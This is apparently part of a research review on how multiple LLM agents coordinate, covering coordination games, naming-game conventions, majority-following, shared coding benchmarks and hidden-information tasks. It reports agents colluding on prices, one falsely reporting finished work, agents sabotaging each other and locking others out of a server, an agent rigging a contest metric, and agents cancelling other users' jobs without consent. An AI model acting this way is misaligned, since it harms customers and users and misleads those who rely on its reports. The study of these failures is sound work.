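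The models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all much weaker than today's best models, so the exact gaps may have changed. Maini and colleagues reduced switching in another model, Qwen2.5-14B, by training it with rewards for keeping its number and giving a coherent reason. Less switching alone would not solve the game, because a group can never reach the target if every member keeps its number.

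### When agents need to differ

In the dining philosophers problem, a standard puzzle in computer science, agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all the agents pick up their left fork at the same moment, they reach a deadlock, in which each waits for a fork that a neighbour holds and nobody can eat until somebody puts a fork down.

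*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested groups of five copies of a model on the dining philosophers problem. On each turn, an agent could grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it held or wait. The instructions explained deadlock and told the agents to avoid it. When all five acted at once without messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90 percent of episodes, Llama 4 Maverick in 77 percent, Grok 4.1 in 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55 percent and GPT-5.2 in 25 percent. Agents that chose actions at random deadlocked in only 13 percent.

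The researchers then changed the rules around Gemini 2.5 Flash without changing the model.

| Arrangement | Episodes ending in deadlock |
|---|---|
| Five agents acting at once | 90% |
| The same, with a memory of the last three or five turns | 85% or 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% |
| An instruction to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% |
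| An instruction to wait a turn or two at times before grabbing | 0% |
| Even-numbered seats grab right first, odd-numbered seats left | 0% |
| Agents act one after another | 0% |
| Ten agents acting at once | 10% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 30 episodes, so a result of 0 percent in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16 percent, but the large differences are still clear. Knowing what had happened did not help the agents, because it gave them no reason to act differently from one another. The seat rule helped because it led agents with different seat numbers to act differently, even though they all received the same instruction. The rule also produced more than twice as many meals as occasional waiting.

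Acting in turn did not help every model. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60 percent of episodes, mostly because its agents kept waiting until time ran out. The result for ten agents is also less reassuring than it looks, because ten agents that always acted alike would all grab the same side and deadlock, just as five would. Adding agents makes deadlock less likely only if their choices vary at least a little. If each agent independently grabbed left with probability 0.8, all five would do so 33 percent of the time, and all ten would do so 11 percent of the time.

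Anthropic has seen the same problem in less artificial work, where 18 of 30 agents gave their branches the same name. In another experiment, agents were free to build anything impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that could compile itself. Although the agents could have talked to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

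In a third experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that retried 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. The agents' similarity is probably only part of the explanation, because an agent trying to get its job accepted has a reason to ask often whatever its partners are like, much as people competing for concert tickets do. But when every agent adopts the same aggressive method at once, the load is higher than it would be if some retried less often.

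### Why likeness helps and hurts

Agents that share a favourite option are more likely to collide when they divide up files, but also more likely to match when they choose a meeting place. If two agents favour the same one of five options, each choosing it 80 percent of the time and otherwise picking evenly among the rest, they match 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for agents with no preferences.

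Copies that need to differ therefore need something they don't have in common, such as a number, a turn or a random draw. A general rule against arbitrary roles can be harmful in these cases. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* includes a game in which two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. One agent has to go first, but neither has a better claim. The rule had fixed the light game, but it raised Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate on the bridge from 14 to 30 percent, as each agent waited for the other.

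### What a match leaves unknown

Agents can match without having the same information or the same reasons. One agent may choose Saturday night because people go out then, and another because it came first in the list. They will stop matching if a different option is listed first. A code based on alphabetical order has a similar weakness, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Hund" comes before "Katze" in German. Several models changed how they played the light game when its rules were translated into German, or when "on" and "off" were replaced with red and blue, although the payoffs were the same.

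Agents with the same information can also fail to match, as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did after reading the same rules. A high coordination index is therefore poor evidence about hidden state. The two agents in the renaming example could have answered all 28 Amsterdam and Nottingham questions identically while holding different versions of utils.py.

Agents can't learn from a partner in a single round. In a ten-round version of the light game, with new labels, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points out of 100 when paired with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. Revealing the answer every time would have earned 50. One-shot failures may therefore overstate how much trouble agents would have in a long collaboration where they can see the results of their choices. Under the instruction against arbitrary codes, both models scored only 50, because they kept revealing the answer when they could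 have built a code together.

One-shot games may also understate how hard it is to coordinate without messages. In these games, the rules are complete, every player has just read them, and nothing changes before the player acts. Agents on a long project have to find out what the options are, act on files they read some time ago, and deal with the effects of mistakes that no score revealed at the time. These experiments measure how often agents choose alike, but not how quickly their information becomes outdated or how much harm a mistake does when it is discovered late.

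## Experiments in which conventions form through repeated contact

Agents that meet more than once can adjust to what their partners did last time. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which members of a population meet in pairs and try to say the same word. They ran it with simple programs and with people before they tried it with language models.

### The naming game, step by step

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, used single letters as the words. Each meeting in their version has five steps:

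1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, the permitted letters in random order, and a record of its last five meetings with the choices and scores.
3. Each chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. Both choices go into each agent's record, and the oldest meeting drops out once the record is full.

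Agents score by matching one partner at a time, and nothing rewards agreement across the population. The prompt describes a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2 and doesn't mention a population, so an agent's record presents several partners as if they were one.

Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 70B chooses between Q and M after each possible start to the game. With no earlier rounds in its record, it chose M 50.8 percent of the time. After a match it nearly always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched to its partner's. The table applies these measurements to a few meetings among four agents. Their first choices are arbitrary, and each later choice is the most likely one.

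| Meeting | Pair | What they remember | What they say | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | Nothing | A: Q, B: M | −50 each |
| 2 | C and D | Nothing | Both M | +100 each |
| 3 | A and C | A said Q and saw M; C matched on M | Both M | +100 each |
| 4 | B and D | B said M and saw Q; D matched on M | B: Q, D: M | −50 each |
| 5 | A and B | A has since matched on M; B has had two mismatches | Both M | +100 each |

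M is now ahead, but D, which has said M both times, would say Q at its next meeting with probability 0.84, copying a letter that B has already given up. B had picked up Q from A, which had also given it up.

### Agreement and bias

Populations of 24 agents choosing from ten letters settled on a single letter within 15 population rounds when the agents ran on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one population round, each agent plays once or twice on average. Llama 2 populations took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

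Some letters won much more often than others. With the whole alphabet available, the winner was always A, because individual agents preferred it. But groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents also favoured certain letters in the ten-letter game, where individual agents had shown no detectable preference on their first choice. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

The measurements for Q and M show how a preference for one letter can arise during play. Suppose two agents mismatch, each switches to the other's letter, and they mismatch again. Their records are now mirror images, so if the model treated the two letters alike, they would be equally likely to match next on Q or on M. Instead, one agent says M with probability 0.55 and the other with probability 0.85, so they match on M 47 percent of the time (0.55 × 0.85) and on Q about 7 percent of the time (0.45 × 0.15). Testing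 an agent at the start of the game would miss this preference, because it is absent when the record is empty and appears only after a particular history.

### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always said the losing letter. If there were enough of them, the whole population switched to it. The share needed ranged from 2 percent of the population for Llama 3 to 67 percent for Llama 2, and also depended on which letter the population had started with. Experiments with people have put the figure at about 25 percent.

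The 2 percent figure comes from a population of 48, so it represents one agent. The Llama 3 agents also remembered only three meetings instead of five, which makes the comparison between models less exact. Llama 3.1 populations that started on their less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

### Are the models recalling the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, make two objections. The first is that the simulation code makes agents drop their other words after a match, so later matches on the same word are unsurprising. The second is that the models' training data probably includes research on coordination games, and the agents may be reproducing its findings. Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the game resembled, what to do after a success and how it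 would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that play would converge.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that dropping words is a standard part of the game and explains only how a pair agrees. Different pairs start by agreeing on different words, so if every agent permanently kept its first successful word, as the models advised, the population would never agree. They also asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, and the models always answered one player, although most published naming games involve populations. They add that a model could not learn from the literature which letter should win, and that a model following the textbook strategy would keep an established word when a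 committed minority challenged it.

Barrie and Törnberg's survey shows that the models have knowledge of this kind of game, but not that this knowledge drives their choices. The reply shows that a memorised outcome is very unlikely, since the winner depends on the model and on what happens during the run. But it doesn't exclude a habit learned from training. A model that had learned to repeat a word after a match and copy its partner after a mismatch would produce both the agreement and the tipping points. Flint Ashery and colleagues would still call the result emergent, because they use that term for any population-wide pattern that comes from local incentives.

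The population also reached agreement even though each agent acted on the false assumption that it had only one partner. The agents therefore lacked the common knowledge that Lewis's full definition of a convention requires.

### Chance and bias in larger groups

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) models mathematically how agents with no preference come to agree. Each agent has a probability of saying each word. A speaker draws a word from its probabilities, and the listener's probabilities move a fraction α of the way towards certainty in that word. For example, if α is 0.2 and a listener evenly split between two words hears "cat", its probability of saying "cat" rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The listener is then more likely to say "cat" to others, so a word first drawn by chance can spread.

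The drift towards one word happens only because listeners can't see the speaker's probabilities. If agents exchanged their full probabilities, a population that began evenly split would stay that way. Instead, each listener treats a randomly drawn word as evidence of a preference the speaker doesn't have. Listeners can estimate a speaker's probabilities more accurately when it sends several draws at once, and in Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, the early drift was weaker when speakers did this.

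A slight bias towards one word can decide which word a large population adopts. If speakers say one word at a time, a favoured word wins in a population of *N* agents with a probability of about 1/(1 + exp(−*Nh*/α)), where *h* measures how far speakers' choices tilt towards it. With α = 0.2 and *h* = 0.01, an otherwise evenly split speaker says the favoured word 50.25 percent of the time. That word wins 60 percent of the time among eight agents, 99 percent among 100, and practically always among 800. GPT-4o populations followed this pattern when choosing between "dog" and "cat". The winner varied from run to run with eight agents, but "cat" won consistently with 800. Tanaka concludes that agreement alone is not evidence that a group has reasoned its way to an answer.

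*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in a wider set of cases. The researchers tested four models on 11 pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different records, so the researchers obtained each model's probabilities for every record and used them to simulate large populations without calling the model again. Smaller runs with live models gave closely matching results.

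Larger populations were more predictable in every case. For example, in an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), the share of agreements on the favoured word for GPT-4o and one pair of words rose from 63 percent to 72, 98 and 100 percent over four increasing population sizes. The population size at which the winner became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

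Populations sometimes settled on a word that single agents did not prefer. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" individually preferred "straight", while populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Populations of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his", and populations of Qwen and Phi-4 on "her", although the individual agents started with nearly identical tendencies. Tanaka's formula describes how a fixed bias is amplified, but it cannot produce a reversal like the one in Llama 3.1, which depends on how a model responds to its record of past interactions. Predicting a population's choice would therefore require testing the model both with and without such a record.

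### Listeners that do not give way

Agreement also depends on how readily an agent gives up its own words. In the classic naming game, each agent keeps a list of words, and the speaker says one from its list. If the word is also on the listener's list, both agents delete all their other words. If it isn't, the listener adds it. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) replaced this check with a language model that answered yes or no. When the model answered yes, both agents deleted their other words, even if the word had not been on the listener's list.

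The three small models that De Nobili and colleagues tested made different errors. Llama 3.1 8B often answered yes for words that were not on its list, while Mistral 7B made few mistakes of either kind. Phi-3 14B answered no for 25 to 70 percent of the words that were on its list, depending on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. According to the abstract, the agents always reach consensus, but 150 Phi-3 agents at the lowest temperature had not reached it after 175,000 meetings, with each holding more than 30 words on average. At the highest temperature, the average list stayed below about four words and shrank to about one within roughly 10,000 meetings. The researchers attribute the difference to list length, since agents with short lists had far fewer words to eliminate.

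The wording of the prompt may explain some of the refusals. It asked, "Do we add w to the list?", where *w* is the proposed word. If the word is already on the list, "no" is a sensible answer. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that a different wording could shift the rates, but they did not test one.

### Who meets whom

Agents on a real team rarely deal with every other agent equally often. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the simulated agents of Flint and colleagues on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 members, where each agent could meet only its neighbours. For three of the four models, agreement took longest when every agent had four neighbours. In the slowest case, it took 12 times as long as when any two agents could meet. When every agent had 16 neighbours, the model in that case took at most 1.8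 times as long with any word pair.

The network usually had no effect on which word won, but GPT-4o populations settled on "tall" over "short" when everyone could meet, and usually on "short" when agents had four neighbours. Fixed neighbours also helped Llama 3.1 populations agree on "young" or "old", which large populations never did when everyone could meet. The effect disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting.

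Position mattered much more for committed agents. On a network where a few agents, called hubs, had far more neighbours than the rest, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 percent when they occupied the hubs, 16 percent when they were placed at random, and 35 percent when they had the fewest neighbours. An orchestrator that talks to every worker is in a similar position to a hub, so a mistaken habit there could spread more easily than the same habit in a worker. This is an inference from the simulations, in which agents exchanged only words and no one gave instructions.

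### Following a visible majority

An agent in the naming game sees one partner at a time. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, published in *Science Advances*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied agents that could see all the others. Each agent held one of two meaningless options. The software repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the others' current choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree.

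The preprint *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reports that after an average of ten updates per agent, groups of 50 agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agreed completely in all 20 runs. Groups running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

Let *m* be the lead of the first option, meaning its share of the group minus the share of the second. For nearly every model, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

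*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1].

The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 30 agents support the first option and 20 the second, *m* is 0.2. An agent then chooses the first option with probability 0.50 if β is 0, 0.60 if β is 1, and 0.82 if β is 3.75.

For small leads, tanh(β*m*) is roughly β*m*, so if everyone updates, a lead of *m* becomes a lead of about β*m*. Leads therefore grow when β is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. When β is just above 1, the group hovers around a partial majority. Complete agreement requires β to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

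The majority force usually fell as groups grew, so most models had a limit on how large a group could be and still agree. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. These are all older models, and the study timed how long 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree in a single run. Today's models could have quite different limits, particularly since the more capable models in the study tended to agree in larger groups.

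The reason the force weakens is unclear. De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference in simple counting tasks as the lists got longer, and attribute the decline to the social setting and the prompt. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the cause is a limit of perception. In that reanalysis, agents always recognised a three-to-one majority at any group size, but had more trouble detecting a narrow majority as the group grew. If this is right, an agent given a running total instead of a thousand separate opinions might not face the same limit.

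### Agreement that outlasts its cause

Following the majority can also keep a group on a choice its members would not otherwise make. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of real opinions, and agents often had their own preference within a pair. They replaced *m* in the formula with *m* + *h*, where *h* measures that preference.

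Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses its preferred option 69 percent of the time, so the group moves towards that option. But if nearly everyone starts with the other option, the group can stay there, with about 94 percent continuing to choose it. If *h* is 0.3, the preference is strong enough to move the group to the preferred option. Groups could get stuck on the less preferred option for most of Gemma 3 27B's opinion pairs, 60 percent of Gemini's and 30 percent of ChatGPT's.

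A group can keep its new position after the agents that caused the change are gone. In one run, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50, waited for the group to change sides and then removed the added agents. The group did not change back, although no agent remembered the newcomers, because each was following the choices it could see. The abstract refers to small numbers of adversarial agents, but 35 is not small relative to a group of 50. On another question, where the group's own preference was stronger, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

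### Prices as a convention that harms outsiders

Unlike a shared word, which benefits everyone who uses it and harms no one else, a shared high price benefits sellers at their customers' expense. In Anthropic's pricing game, the sellers' wholesale price was 10, and one agent used the private channel in the first round to argue that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Anthropic also describes the sellers' price-matching through the public listings board, without private channels, as collusion.

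Identical prices alone would not prove tacit coordination. Competing sellers with the same costs should also end up charging the same price, just above 10. Anthropic's account gives no price level for the version without private channels, so the size of any harm to customers is unknown. Agents running on the same model with the same costs may also arrive at the same price without responding to each other. Giving the sellers different models, or hiding the board, would help separate these explanations.

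There is still good reason to think a public board can support high prices. Suppose four sellers pay 10 per unit for a product, and 100 customers each buy one unit per round at any price up to 14. If all four sellers charge 14 and split the customers equally, each earns 100 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 takes every customer and earns 399 that round. If the others see the cut and charge 10 from then on, the seller earns nothing more.

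Let δ be the probability that the game continues for another round. Keeping to 14 earns 100/(1 − δ) on average, which exceeds 399 when δ is above about 0.75. With *n* sellers, the threshold is roughly 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight. If the others took five rounds to notice the cut, the cheating seller would have all the customers during that time, and the threshold for four sellers would rise to 0.94. A public board exposes a cut at once, which makes high prices easier to sustain.

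The response has to be severe enough to deter a seller from undercutting its rivals. If rivals merely matched the price of 13.99 one round later, the seller would gain 299 immediately and lose only 0.25 a round afterwards. A price war, or a response so quick that customers have no time to switch, would remove the incentive to undercut. Drivers have no similar incentive to break their convention, since nobody gains by being the only one on the wrong side of the road.

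Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition. Economists often use the word for any arrangement in which the prospect of retaliation keeps prices above the competitive level, whether or not the firms communicate directly. Competition law in the United States and the European Union generally requires an agreement or some other coordination between firms, and does not forbid a firm from independently responding to a price it can see. The private messages in Anthropic's game would be straightforward evidence of an agreement. The listings board is harder to judge, because customers could pay the same high price as they would under an agreement, but they also need public prices to shop around.

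The sellers did not need to know one another's plans, because all that mattered to them was the posted price, which was public, current and easy to check. Another of Anthropic's experiments used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The agents could talk to each other, yet they all betrayed their partners at the same moment. Similar agents may therefore abandon an arrangement together as readily as they adopt one.

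### Where there is a right answer

Most of these experiments give the agents no reason to prefer one option over another, so researchers can see agreement form and persist without any basis for the choice. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". The agents in his study did not have to divide up work, combine different information or face the consequences of a bad choice.

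Dolan also describes a test by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia that did have right answers. Models had to say which of two lines matched a third in length, and they always answered correctly when asked alone. When told in the prompt that other participants had chosen the wrong line, the models began to choose it too, and did so more often if the others were described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots". The models were shown the lines, so they could have checked the group's answer.

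Similar errors can occur in a software team. ScienceAlert gives the example of agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the codebase. Each use makes the function more common and so more likely to be chosen again, though no one has compared it with the alternatives. Popularity makes a word a good choice in the naming game, but a popular function may still be slow, and an agent can find that out only by measuring it.

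## Experiments in which agents share a task but not their information

Agents on a real project usually have different jobs and different information, so each agent's work has to fit with work it may never have seen, and making the same choice as the others isn't enough. Researchers study this by splitting a task among several agents and comparing the result with what one agent achieves when it has all the information.

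### Two features and one merge

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task asks for two new features in the same program. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote combined solutions to confirm that the two features can coexist. But in 77 percent of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so two programmers working separately would probably make conflicting changes.

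Each run has four steps:

1. Each agent receives a private copy of the program and a description of its own feature, but not of its partner's.
2. The agents work at the same time, taking up to 100 actions each. They can message each other in ordinary English but can't see each other's files.
3. Software merges the two sets of changes. If Git's ordinary merge doesn't produce a working result, the software tries keeping both agents' lines, and then uses a small language model to clear up trivial conflicts.
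4. The merged program has to pass the tests for both features, which the agents never see.

In the solo version, one agent writes both features. The table gives the share of tasks completed, calculated from the counts that Khatua and colleagues report.

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
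| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Khatua and colleagues report that the two leading models succeed about 25 percent of the time in pairs, roughly half their solo rate. A solo agent also has to pass both sets of tests, so the scoring does not explain the gap.

Success fell as teams grew, from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four on a subset of 46 tasks. These tasks were evidently easier than average, since pairs did much better on them than on the whole benchmark. We would expect some decline if each new agent brings another feature that has to work. If agents succeeded independently, a rate of 68.6 percent for two would imply 57 percent for three and 47 percent for four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that the agents were also interfering with one another.

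The decline was less steep in *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams on planning tasks in simulated physical settings. Average success fell from 48.8 percent with two agents to 45.8 percent with three and 43.1 percent with four.

### Where to edit and what to build

Agents in CooperBench spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not raise the success rate. With the full merging procedure, GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9 percent of the time with or without messages. With only Git's ordinary merge, they succeeded 20.4 percent of the time with messages and 13.9 percent without, so the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that the full procedure could repair.

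Pairs of agents had a conflict in 29.4 percent of runs when either agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5 percent when neither did. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned line numbers and file names more often. These correlations don't prove that an early plan prevents conflicts, although the pattern held for both easy and hard tasks.

Agents can agree on where to edit without agreeing on what to build. In one run, two agents each had to add a setting to a function that sorts items into groups. Agent 1's setting controlled whether "CA" and "ca" counted as the same group, which they were supposed to by default. Agent 2's setting reversed the order of the groups. The agents exchanged ten messages, totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit.

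To avoid a conflict, agent 2 added both settings to its own copy. It then wrongly reported that agent 1's setting treated "CA" and "ca" as different by default. Neither agent noticed the error because they had not confirmed the default with each other or compared the code. Khatua and colleagues call agreement about lines of code spatial coordination and agreement about behaviour semantic coordination. Git can detect many spatial failures but can miss semantic ones, as in the renaming example.

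### Why pairs failed

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted them by underlying cause. In 42 percent, which they call failures of expectation, an agent had been clear about its work but its partner acted as though that work wasn't happening. For example, agent A said it would call a function that B was providing, and B said where it would put the related code. A then wrote its part as if B's code would not exist, and the merge failed.

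Another 32 percent were failures of commitment, in which an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 of a file and later reported that it had finished, but the merged program did not contain the check. The agent's partner had relied on the report and had no way to verify it.

The remaining 26 percent were communication failures. In one run, an agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" Its partner never answered, and both carried on without a decision.

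The order of the causes is uncertain because there were only 50 runs. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 29 to 56 percent for expectation and 16 to 40 percent for communication. Some of these runs might also have failed with a single agent, since even the best solo agents failed on about half of the tasks.

### Trusting what an agent cannot see

Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to failures of expectation. Developers train models to look for evidence and be wary of unsupported assertions, because users sometimes try to mislead them. In CooperBench, however, an agent can't inspect its partner's files. If the partner reports a new function, the agent won't find it in its own copy of the files and may carry on as if the function did not exist.

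One of their examples fits this explanation. Agent A reported that it had renamed a function from edit_file to edit_files and changed it to handle several files at once. Agent B replied that it would continue with the version it could see. After the merge, the program passed a list of files to B's code, which was written to take a single file name, and crashed.

The researchers did not test this hypothesis. Agents can also be too trusting. In the grouping example, neither agent questioned the other's reports. In Anthropic's test with four scouts, one of which lied, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 percent as the lies became more frequent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent. A model trained only to trust its partners more might do better in CooperBench but worse with an unreliable scout. Reports that a partner can check would help in both cases. For example, an agent could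 paste the exact first line of its new function, including the default values, and its partner could compare that line with its own code.

### How far the gap has closed

Later tests suggest that agents do much better when they can see each other's code. CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*, which does not name the model used, compares several arrangements on the same 50 pairs of features. Two agents that could only exchange messages passed 13, two agents that shared code through Git passed 28, and a solo agent passed 24.

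On the full benchmark, pairs with shared Git still did slightly worse than a solo agent. CooperBench (2026) reports that in a May 2026 run, GPT-5.5 passed 56 percent of the tasks alone and 51 percent in pairs. The gap was 20 percentage points with GPT-5, but those pairs had only messages, so the newer model may not be the only reason the gap shrank.

Another model showed no such improvement. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Relic* that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 26 of 47 pairs of features when working alone and 13 when working as two peers. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.6 is among today's strongest models, so the gap could now be smaller. Teams can also beat a solo agent when they have more structure, such as a lead agent with a shared task list or rules that software enforces.

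Sharing code introduced a new kind of failure. In 32 percent of the GPT-5.5 pairs, both agents submitted identical changes after each had copied the other's work through Git. They had the same information, but they kept the solution to one feature and lost the other.

Flaws in the benchmark do not explain the gap. Du and colleagues concluded that 183 of the 652 pairs had tests that did not match the descriptions given to the agents. For example, one description named a setting "compress", while the test used "compression". Without these pairs, GPT-5.5's success rate rises to 66 percent for a solo agent and 59 percent for two peers, which slightly widens the gap.

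Merging work done in parallel seems to be a large part of the problem. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) looked for features that a solo agent had completed but a team had broken. This happened in 7 of 28 pairs when agents worked in parallel and then merged, and in none when each agent started from its partner's finished code. Working in sequence removes the need to predict what a partner will write, but it loses the time saved by working in parallel.

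### Facts scattered across a group

Agents can also fail to combine information when they have no code to merge. In Anthropic's hidden-profile task, where facts are scattered among the agents, each group of four discussed two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, and only the facts unique to each agent showed that the other was better.

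Anthropic ran 400 discussions per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running the other models. The weaker groups did worse than a coin toss because the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could solve the problem once the information was in one place.

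A small example shows why discussion favours what everyone already knows. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Adams and Baker. All four know the same two points in Baker's favour, and each also knows a different point in favour of Adams. Every agent starts out preferring Baker, two points to one, although together the agents know four points in favour of Adams and only two in favour of Baker.

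If each agent mentions one of its three facts at random, a given point about Baker comes up with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴, or 80 percent, because any of the four agents can raise it, while a given point about Adams comes up with probability 33 percent, because only one agent can. If all four agents then say they prefer Baker, an agent with a good fact about Adams seems to face three independent opinions, even though all of them rest on the same two facts.

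Anthropic notes that human groups show the same pattern. People either never mention facts that only they know, or don't press them once a consensus has formed. In the experiment, the vote alone can't show which of these happened, because the group could reach the same wrong decision whether an agent withheld its fact or stated it and was ignored. In the first case the group needs better sharing, and in the second it needs to give more weight to a lone dissenter.

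Giving dissenters more weight is also risky, because in the scout test the dissenting source was the one that lied. Anthropic argues that no single level of trust would work in both tests, and that trust has to depend on the source and the evidence.

### Three instructions for one program

The agents in the hidden-profile test all had the goal of choosing the best option. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model received conflicting instructions. Each was told to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about one another. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, and each run lasted four hours.

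With every model tested, the agents soon mistook one another for saboteurs. This was understandable, since each agent could see somebody undoing its work but not the instruction behind it. The agents began to undo one another's changes and protect their own, and in many runs the conflict escalated until one agent shut the others out of the server.

In 98 percent of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents reached a truce in which all three agreed on how to end the conflict. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. The 98 percent figure describes how the runs ended and is little evidence of how the agents behaved before that. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done.

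Agents often reached a truce by explaining their instructions, cleaning up the damage and asking for a human to step in. Once they learned of the other instructions, they realised they were not under attack, but the backend could still be moved to only one language. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents gave up what their users had asked for.

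### Agents that serve different people

Conflicts between users are often milder than this, and a compromise is possible. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each act for a different person but draw on the same limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and plan to release 74 of them as a benchmark called MAMUBench. They compared teams in which each person had a separate agent to a single coordinator agent that served everyone.

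In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight token budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers' agents had to get changes merged before a deadline, but there wasn't time to merge every change. In the third, agents had to move routine appointments to book urgent patients into a full clinic. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents on the team could message each other.

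| Setting | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Merge queue | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, each patient's facts in one call | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 83% | 71% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | Same as above | 85% | 70% |

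In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals, reservations and trips, and one user in each group made a specific request. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the team did.

In larger teams, often no agent did the work. In the token-budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action on the jobs fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82 to 25 percent.

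A low group score does not always mean that the agents served their users badly. No agent was instructed to maximise the group score, and an agent that defends its own user's less important job may be doing what that user wants. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, although the users whose jobs were cut might well object.

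### Missing, unused and conflicting

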